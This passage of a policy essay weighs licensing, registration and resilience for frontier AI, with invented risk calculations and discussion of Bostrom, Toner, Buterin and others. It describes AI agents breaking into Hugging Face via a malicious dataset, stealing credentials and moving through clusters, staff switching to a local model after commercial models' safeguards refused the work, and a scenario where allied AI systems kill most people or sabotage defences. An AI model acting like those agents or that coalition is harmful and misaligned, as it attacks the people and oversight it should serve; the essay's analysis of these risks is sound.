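| Agreement on chip supply | governments that import advanced chips | developers in countries with weak rules |

Critics can fairly object that a government might adopt a licence because it is modest, then add these measures one by one until it has the broad monitoring system the licence was supposed to avoid. Even the know-your-customer proposal goes beyond checking a company's name. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies identify risky customers by considering where the customers' internet connections originate and whether they exchange large amounts of data with certain countries.

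Supporters reply that these rules would affect only a few firms. Egan and Heim expect their threshold to affect a small number of customers at a small number of cloud companies, because most people who use AI chips need either very little compute or a great deal. According to Belfield, the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so a register of them would not cover ordinary computers.

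The reply is convincing as long as the threshold stays near the frontier. It weakens as the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, because officials would then have to lower the threshold and check more customers. Broad checks can be expensive, as in finance, where American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Detailed checks on everyone who rents a dozen chips, enough to run a stolen model, would also cover many universities and start-ups with no connection to frontier AI.

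## What licensing prevents under different threat assumptions

How much a licence prevents depends on where a catastrophe is likely to start, and people who agree about how licences work can still disagree about that. A licence that can't reach foreign, covert or downloaded models may still be worth having if most of the danger comes from the companies it covers.

### A calculation with invented numbers

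Suppose that *n* licensed developers each have a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and *m* unlicensed developers each have a chance *q*. The year passes safely only if every one of them avoids a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n (1-q)^m.$$

The table compares two worlds, each with five licensed firms whose licence conditions cut *p* from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. One world has no unlicensed developers, and the other has twenty, each with a 1 percent chance per year. All the inputs are hypothetical.

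| Chance of at least one catastrophe | No unlicensed developers | Twenty unlicensed developers |
|---|---|---|
| One year, no licensing | 9.6 percent | 26 percent |
| One year, licensing | 2.5 percent | 20 percent |
| Ten years, no licensing | 64 percent | 95 percent |
| Ten years, licensing | 22 percent | 90 percent |

The licence lowers the chance of a catastrophe in a given year by about seven percentage points without the twenty unlicensed developers, and by about six with them. But far more risk remains when they are present. The licence raises the average wait for a catastrophe from about 10 years to 40 without them, but only from just under four years to just under five with them, so in that case it mostly postpones a catastrophe.

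A badly designed licence could even increase the risk. If its burdens led eight new developers to work abroad or in secret, and each added a 1 percent risk per year, the yearly total would return to 10 percent, erasing the gain from licensing.

Multiplying the chances works only if the catastrophes are independent, and shared technology makes them dependent. If all five firms rely on one safeguard that has a 2 percent chance of failing everywhere at once, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 2 percent instead of 9.6 percent, but all five firms could have one at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) warn in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would make shared failures more likely, because thousands of applications would depend on a handful of models.

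Theft also links the two groups. Weights stolen from one firm can create several new unlicensed developers, so *m* depends partly on how well the licensed firms guard their models. A security condition therefore lowers both *p* and *m*, and the table understates its value. Competition is another link, because when one firm hurries, the others have a reason to hurry too.

Nobody knows the true values of *p* and *q* either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that insurers can estimate risks from past car accidents and poker players can calculate them from the rules, but AI forecasters have no comparable basis. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Carpenter (2024) likewise lists deep uncertainty about harms among the reasons that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly.

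A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how much risk each firm poses. According to Baker Botts, the incidents that leading laboratories recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. But if five firms each had a 2 percent chance of catastrophe per year, they would still have a 74 percent chance of getting through three years without one, compared with 93 percent if each firm's annual risk were 0.5 percent. The formula is therefore useful for comparing policies, not for forecasting.

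### Accidents at the leading firms

The case for licensing is strongest if the main danger is accidents at the leading firms, because *m* and *q* then hardly matter. Anderljung and colleagues give a technical reason to start with these firms. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute, but particular skills can appear suddenly, and nobody can test every task a general model might perform. The firms training the most capable models are therefore likely to meet new dangers first, and they may not learn how important it was to contain a model until someone has published or stolen it.

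A licence has to cover work inside the company to prevent such accidents. A law can easily miss this work, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have applied to the internal test that prompted it.

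To estimate the effect of that gap in the example, suppose half of each firm's 2 percent comes from internal work and half from released models. If a licence cuts only the released-model half by three-quarters, *p* falls to 1.25 percent and the yearly total for five firms falls from 9.6 to 6.1 percent. If it cuts both halves by three-quarters, the total falls to 2.5 percent.

If accidents are the main threat, a licence that covers internal development is probably the best single tool, provided enforcement is strong enough to make firms comply. Identity checks on everyone who rents a dozen chips would add little.

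### Misuse by customers

A customer's attack also counts towards *p*, because the licensed firm supplied the model. The firm can vet its customers and block suspicious requests, but the same request can be innocent or harmful depending on who makes it. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of persuasive writing, which a company might want for its internal messages and a propagandist for disinformation. Almost any attempt to stop the propagandist will also hinder the company to some extent.

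Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a rival school that would regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, so that developers can experiment freely. That approach suits ordinary fraud but is much less suitable for an attack that kills thousands, because the punishment comes too late and some attackers don't fear it.

People who want to misuse a licensed model can also switch to another one. Suppose there are 100 such people and the licensed model's safeguards stop 75 of them. If an open-weight model then becomes as capable and 60 of the 75 switch to it, 85 of the 100 can carry out their plans. The licensed firm's *p* still looks low because most of the risk has moved into *q*.

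Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. The largest training runs are a frontier target, while a novice's ability to make smallpox is a fixed one, which gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She compares containing a fixed capability to nuclear control in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

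A licence therefore works well against misuse as long as licensed models are clearly better than free ones. Free models have been measured to lag by several months, so licensing provides a real but short-lived benefit each time a new dangerous capability appears.

### One actor among many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom examines the case in which almost anyone could cause a catastrophe. He imagines that a nuclear bomb had turned out to need only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, so that any science student could work out how to build one. Harsh laws would not prevent the destruction of cities, because in a large population a few people would use the bomb out of hatred, as part of an extortion plot or just to see what happens. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual".

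His hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point produce a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 percent of humanity or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

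If it is true, modest reductions in the number of dangerous people achieve surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. His reasoning is that nobody knows how many such people it would take. The answer might be one or many thousands. Suppose it could lie anywhere across five orders of magnitude, with each equally likely. Halving the number of dangerous people helps only if the answer falls between the old number and the new one, and that gap covers

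$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{5} \approx 0.06$$

of the range, or 6 percent. A licence that halved the number of people with access to a dangerous model would help about as little, by the same reasoning.

Two papers on biotechnology put numbers on the problem. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models how long a civilisation lasts when many people can end it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the idea to people with advanced genetic skills. If *m* people each have a small yearly chance *q* of releasing a plague that ends civilisation, the median time until one of them does so is approximately

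$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{mq}.$$

If 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a plague, the median time until one of them does, *T*, is about 3.8 years. If the plague also required expensive staff and equipment, only 2,755 organisations might be capable of causing it, and *T* would be 251 years. But if just one of those organisations had a 15 percent chance per year, *T* would fall to 4.2 years.

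The last figure shows that a single reckless actor can outweigh thousands of careful ones. If that actor is a known company, licensing can restore most of the lost time by stopping it, but licensing does nothing against a hidden group.

Bostrom sees licences as partial protection. He suggests using them to discourage amateur genetic engineering, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines. He also notes that a new technology may at first require special equipment, in which case screening a small group of experts could provide a few years of protection.

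For the worst cases, however, he thinks only constant surveillance would be enough. He describes a wearable device with cameras and microphones that would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He acknowledges that the dangers of such a system are serious but says almost nothing about them. Anyone deciding whether to build it would have to weigh those dangers, since a government that could watch everyone could use this power against its opponents.

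The crucial question for AI is whether having a model would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. If they are right, *q* for a typical person with a downloaded model is tiny, and governments can keep it small by controlling those later steps. If future models remove most of those steps, licensing a few developers will be far too weak, as Bostrom's argument implies.

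### A hostile state

A licensing regime has no authority over a foreign government. The formula is also less useful for states, because a state's *q* changes with what it thinks its rivals are doing.

Bostrom illustrates this with a variation on the Manhattan Project. Its scientists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Suppose they had instead found a 1 percent chance that it would, and needed ten more years to be sure. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would accept the risk and get the bomb first. A licensing agency in one country could order its companies to wait, but this might only let a less careful rival abroad take the lead. Preventing that requires an agreement between the governments.

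Licensing still has two uses here. It can require companies to protect their weights from foreign spies, which delays a rival even if it doesn't stop one. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but Bostrom cites the historical judgment that the Soviets would have built one within another year or two without them. Licensing could also help a government keep its side of an agreement, because a government that cannot stop its own companies cannot credibly promise that they will stop.

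Toner considers chip export controls more realistic against states, which need huge clusters to train frontier models, than against terrorists, who need only a few chips. If a hostile state is the main danger, licensing can at best support export controls, security work and diplomacy.

### What defenders can do with a delay

Toner calls the lag between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. A licence that only delays the spread of a capability can therefore prevent harm, as long as defenders use the delay to prepare.

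Suppose defenders need *D* months to prepare, the capability takes *L* months to spread from the frontier, and good forecasts give them *F* months of warning before it reaches the frontier. Society is exposed for

$$E = D - L - F$$

months, or not at all if the result is negative. If hospitals need 18 months to repair their computer systems, with a lag of six months and a forecast of three, they are exposed for nine months. A licence that adds four months to the lag cuts this to five. If the hospitals start work only when the attacks begin, the extra months merely move the same exposure to a later date.

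For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

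She supports limited efforts to slow the spread of dangerous models, and better forecasting, because both lengthen the buffer. She opposes indefinite efforts to keep a capability from spreading. A licence can lengthen *L*, but only until the fastest unlicensed rival catches up.

The buffer may also be too short. Toner worries that AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to human misuse. People have long experience adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves. A delay might still help researchers prepare for such machines, though nothing in her argument implies that it would be enough.

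### Licensing and resilience

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that licensing would delay proliferation by "at most" a few years. Malicious developers could ignore the law, and monitoring data centres would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as training became cheaper. Their main example was Falcon, then one of the best open models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices they found, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, this would cost about $800,000 to $2.3 million. They also expected licensing to concentrate power in a few companies and make it easier for them to dismiss outside critics.

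The claims that licensing is unenforceable and that it would entrench the largest firms are in tension, since a law that everyone ignores can't protect anyone from competition. Both can be true if honest companies obey and dishonest ones don't. That would be a poor result and a reason to keep the licence requirements light and the threshold high, but licensing could still help prevent accidents at the companies that obey.

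By 2026 they had reduced their estimate of the delay to a few months. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their model is the response to computer worms, which once caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their products and distributed repairs faster, without governments restricting access to computers. The companies often used the same automatic flaw-finding tools that attackers could download.

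They describe a government intervention as more extraordinary if it acts on expected harms, burdens people who did not cause those harms, or bypasses the normal political process. A licensing law would do the first two. The June 2026 order to Anthropic did all three, since Commerce issued it without a new law. They fear that a government relying on such measures would keep extending them and neglect defences, which would make the damage worse once a dangerous model spread anyway. But they accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time, which brings them close to Toner's position.

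Resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, needs funding and cooperation from hospitals, power companies, local governments and many others, while a restriction needs only a few people's approval. It also requires a good enough defence to exist. Bostrom considers the possibility that for some technologies the attacker will always have the advantage, in which case a delay would end with no better defence in place. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism draws mainly on cybersecurity, where defenders can repair software more quickly than a society can repair human bodies after the release of a new virus.

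Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, treat adaptation as a complement to controlling which models exist and how they spread. They argue that such control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread. Anderljung and colleagues also welcome adaptation, although their paper concentrates on developers.

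In the invented example, the better approach depends on the number of unlicensed developers. Suppose stronger defences halve every developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, licensed or not. With twenty unlicensed developers, the total yearly risk falls from 26 to 14 percent, a larger drop than the licence achieves by cutting the five firms' risk by three-quarters. With no unlicensed developers, the defences reduce the total from 9.6 to 4.9 percent, while the licence reduces it to 2.5 percent. Using both with twenty unlicensed developers would bring the total down to about 11 percent.

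## Whether a balance among many developers needs only a register

The catastrophe formula treats every additional developer as an additional source of danger. Some writers think that most additional developers would be a source of protection, because their AI systems could defend against the dangerous ones. Their case for light regulation has four steps:

1. Many developers and users have AI systems of similar ability.
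2. Nearly all of them use these systems lawfully.
3. The lawful systems detect and repel attacks by the few that people misuse.
4. The government therefore only needs to know who the developers are, and a register can tell it.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, argued for the second and third steps in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argues that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as no one can guarantee that a pen is. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the full model inside a few companies and let everyone else use only a restricted service. Anyone who wants power would then try to steal a full model, train one or take control of a company that has one. Howard would rather give everyone full access, because he thinks most people would use it "to create,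 and to protect".

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a scenario in which a coalition of AI systems kills almost everyone in 2030. In his view, the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings. He thinks defence is hopeless only if one actor gets far ahead of all the others.

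Neither Howard nor Buterin proposes a register as the whole answer. Howard would regulate risky uses of AI and require people to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. Buterin supports transparency rules for AI companies and leans towards a treaty on the most advanced hardware. The fourth step therefore goes beyond what either of them argues, and it depends on how sound the first three are.

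### How closely matched developers are

Followers are fairly close behind the leading AI developers. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in general capability, and AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, says that open-weight models have closed the gap, but AISI's results don't support so strong a claim. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* gives a longer lag of 6 to 18 months and welcomes the delay because it leaves time to monitor new capabilities without eliminating open models. The article also expects the best open-weight models to fall further behind soon.

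A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best model can complete doubles every *T* months. A developer that is *L* months ahead can then handle tasks

$$2^{L/T}$$

times as long as its follower can. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of six months, the leader's tasks are twice as long. If progress speeds up until the doubling time is two months, they are eight times as long, although the follower is still only six months behind.

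Having similar models doesn't give two organisations similar power. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos to a whole system that includes substantial computing power and specialised software around the model. This is partly good news for small defenders, since a smaller model in a well-built system might find similar flaws more cheaply. But a company with 100 times as many chips can run about 100 times as many copies of the same model.

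Joining the leading developers has also become more expensive. In 2023 Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which was about 1.4 percent of the $7 billion in annual revenue he reported for the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies. A $1 billion system, within the range Ball and Ramakrishnan gave in 2025, would take 14 percent.

Even a real balance would carry a risk of disaster that its supporters tend to overlook. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an unregulated race, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent, because each team takes less care. The balance argument needs many closely matched developers, but firms have the most reason to cut corners under those conditions, and a register would not change that incentive.

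### Lawful users as defenders

Most people who use AI are surely not attackers, as Howard says, but they are not defenders unless they make an effort to be. A shop that uses a model to write advertisements does nothing to protect the local hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan, who prefer resilience to licensing, concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk.

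One way to recruit more defenders would be to make them liable for weak security. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, suggests that the owner or operator of equipment should be liable if an AI hacks into it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The title is short for "defensive acceleration", a programme of speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it. Liability would give a power company a strong reason to secure its machines, but it would help less with a small hospital that can't afford security experts.

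Defenders also need good tools before attackers get them. Anthropic tried to arrange this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and some 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

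Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, or about 6 percent, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the company's website. The Cloud Security Alliance also gives a misleading figure of less than 1 percent, which compares the 97 fixes with all 10,000 discoveries. The 97 cover only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, while partners were also looking for flaws in their own software.

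Many of the reports were probably only days or weeks old, so the low figure does not mean that maintainers were ignoring them, but it does show that the delay is now in fixing flaws. At about 100 fixes every six weeks, maintainers would need about 90 weeks to fix the remaining 1,500. On AISI's figures, open-weight models would catch up in four to seven months. Maintainers may well speed up, especially with AI to write the repairs, but they would have to work three to five times as fast to finish by then.

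In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders check. If he is right, attackers may already have tools as good as the ones Anthropic restricted.

Critics of staged access disagree with Anthropic about who should be on the list. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* warns that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait for the best tools. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and expects them to harm security in the long run. Wider access would bring in more defenders, but the model could also leak from any organisation added to the list, or an insider there could misuse it. The figures from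 Glasswing suggest that money for maintainers would help more than a longer list, since the partners were already finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, because once everyone has excellent tools for finding flaws, developers will run them before releasing any software, and attackers will find little left to exploit. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts. His argument is persuasive for new software whose developers care about security, but it doesn't apply to old devices, many of which run closed software that nobody maintains any more. Hugging Face notes that AI is making it easier to analyse such software from the outside, so attackers may be able to find flaws that nobody is left to fix.

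### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best recent test of whether one AI system can repel another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacking agents used a malicious dataset to run their code on one of the company's computers. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

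Hugging Face discovered the break-in with its own AI system, which uses language models to pick out real warnings from daily security alerts. To work out what the agents had done, its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

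The case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that will not refuse them. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats it as clear evidence that open models make defence easier, but an open-weight model is only one way to meet that need. Commercial developers could also approve incident responders in advance, and a licence could require them to do so. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, says that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

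The case only partly supports the third step of the balance argument. Hugging Face's defences limited the damage, but the agents had already reached internal data and credentials. The company later changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response over that weekend was slower. Hugging Face is also an AI company with expert staff and its own chips, and an organisation without these, such as a town council, might not have noticed the same intruder.

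### When a single success is enough

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will look more like fraud prevention than like nonproliferation. Banks make fraud difficult, catch much of it and absorb the remaining losses. But if defenders have a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63 percent. That risk is tolerable for a bank, but not for a society if each successful attempt would cause an epidemic.

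Buterin takes on the biological case directly. He estimates that better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that quick tests could cut it threefold by telling people to stay at home, and that simple ways of strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average. If that number is *R*₀ without any measures, then with all three it is

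$$R = \frac{R_0}{4 \times 3 \times 1.5} = \frac{R_0}{18}.$$

Textbooks usually give measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, an *R*₀ of 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. If it were 15, Buterin's measures would reduce it to about 0.8, so the outbreak would die out.

That result depends on nearly everyone adopting the measures. If each measure worked in only half of the situations in which people infect each other, independently of the other two, the fourfold cut would shrink to 1.6, the threefold cut to 1.5 and the last one to 1.2. Together they would reduce the spread by a factor of 2.9 instead of 18, and each person with measles would infect about five others. Partial adoption might still stop a disease that spreads less easily, but an attacker could choose a more contagious one.

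Buterin argues that his defences would make a complete victory in a biological war unlikely, and that a powerful AI might then decide not to attack. He does not claim that they would make such a war safe. The argument is reasonable for an attacker that weighs its chances and has something to lose, but it barely applies to the people Bostrom worries about, who would accept their own destruction.

The number of friendly AI developers also matters less here than in cybersecurity. A rival's model can help design a vaccine, but people still have to test, make and deliver it while the disease spreads. The more promising defences act on materials and equipment. Howard suggests that if desktop DNA printers turned out to be dangerous, securing them all would be a big job but far less invasive than restricting the world's computers. Kapoor and Narayanan would also pay trusted experts to try to make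 dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in existing controls. These are good proposals, but they control who can obtain dangerous things, so they do not show that a balance among AI developers is enough.

### Systems that share a weakness

Ten defenders protect a society much better than one only if they do not all make the same mistake. Suppose each of ten AI systems would miss a given attack 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if 5 percent of attacks exploit a blind spot that all ten share, at least 5 percent of attacks will get through, and adding a hundred more systems with the same blind spot will not reduce that share.

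Different developers' models are likely to share blind spots because they are trained with similar methods and on much of the same public text. Distillation can also pass a teacher model's flaws to its student. Hugging Face calls a closed product a single point of failure because only one company can see and fix the code. Many more people can fix flaws in a popular open-weight model, but everyone who downloads it gets the same flaws.

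The July break-in included a small example of correlated failure. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face tried more than one commercial model, and all failed for the same reason. A model from a different country worked. One incident cannot show how common such failures are, but it suggests that variety among models matters more than their number.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more extreme version of the problem. In the scenario that Vitalik Buterin criticises, the best AI systems have formed a coalition, and people would depend on those same systems to develop their defences. The systems could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor one. Buterin's reply works only if power is spread among many more independent systems than the scenario assumes. He would probably agree, since he wants individuals to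 have their own loyal AI to help them resist manipulation by stronger systems. It is unclear whether a weaker assistant could recognise manipulation by a much stronger system.

### What a licence does to newcomers

If safety depends on having many developers, a licence could make the world more dangerous by keeping new ones out. Howard calls licensing "a potent centralization force", because a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones. He adds that leading companies already have more data and use their best models to build better ones, so their lead tends to grow even without licensing.

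Licence fees are probably a smaller burden than delay. An annual fee of $10 million would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 2 percent for one earning $500 million. A laboratory without revenue that spends $2 billion a year would spend $500 million while it waited three months for permission to release its first model, although its researchers could do useful work in the meantime. A large competitor would still be selling its older models.

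Other licensed fields give only a rough idea of how many newcomers a licence deters. Thousands of American organisations hold licences for radioactive materials, so a licence that takes a few weeks to obtain need not restrict a field to a few members. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all came close to the frontier even though China reviews public AI services before launch. But these examples leave out the companies that gave up or never applied. Certification of large airliners is strict, and two manufacturers, Boeing and Airbus, dominate the market, but developing an airliner costs so much that few companies would try even without a regulator. Frontier AI is closer in cost to airliners than to radioactive materials, so it is hard to say how much a licence would add to the barrier that cost already creates.

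Supporters of regulation usually reply that high thresholds spare newcomers. Buterin defended California's SB 1047 on this ground against critics who called it a threat to open-source AI. Its main cost threshold was $100 million, and he thought even Meta's Llama 3 was probably below it. But he too doubted that training costs would remain a good guide to what a model can do.

A high threshold protects small companies as long as they stay small. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require large developers to undergo yearly audits and a government evaluation before release. OpenAI says the plan would not create unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, replies in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the audits and evaluations would work as a "tollbooth" when a start-up tries to enter the top group.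 Khan adds that the effect depends on the threshold and the division of costs, both of which OpenAI left open. This complicates the balance argument, because the requirements would begin to apply to a company just as it becomes able to challenge the leaders.

Leading companies could also shape the rules, which economists call regulatory capture. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal testing centre CAISI would develop its methods with the companies whose models it tests. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology, and in AI that is usually the companies. A leading developer might sincerely recommend the tests it already runs, and a newcomer with a different approach to safety would then have to pay for tests that fit its model badly.

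Khan proposes fairly practical remedies, starting with the agency publishing proposed changes, letting anyone comment and giving reasons for its decisions. Because there are only about five leading laboratories, government staff could also do the assessments themselves, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors. If taxpayers covered the cost, or if fees rose with revenue, a newcomer would pay little. These measures would reduce the harm to competition but not remove the delay.

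A register avoids most of these problems because developers do not have to wait for approval and there are no tests for a leading company to design. This is a strong reason to prefer registration to a licence for anyone who thinks competition among developers is the main source of safety.

### Measuring the balance

People who favor a balance among many developers have their own reason to want a register. Their argument starts with a factual claim about how evenly power is spread among developers, and somebody should check it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the chief task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about what developers are doing and how dangerous it is. The distribution of power among developers is part of that uncertainty.

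A list of names would not answer the question. Officials would also need to know roughly how much computing power each developer has. Economists often describe concentration in a market by an effective number of firms,

$$N = \frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2},$$

where each *s* is one firm's share of the total. Five developers with 20 percent of the computing power each give an *N* of 5. If the shares are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, *N* is only 2.4, although the register still lists five names.

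Similar questions could reveal shared weaknesses. If developers had to state which existing model they started from, whose outputs they trained on and whose safeguards they use, officials might find that eight apparently independent systems come from two originals. New York's register doesn't collect this information. Even with a better register, officials would also need public tests like those AISI runs to include foreign developers.

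The figures might show that the balance is disappearing, but a register gives officials no power to respond. Buterin, one of the best-known advocates of decentralised defence, is prepared to consider a far stronger power than licensing a dozen companies if lighter rules are not enough. Governments would register industrial AI hardware and check where it is, so that they could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. In a more advanced version, each chip would stop working unless three international bodies renewed its permission every week. Consumer computers would be exempt, and he expects the system to do developers little harm until someone uses it.
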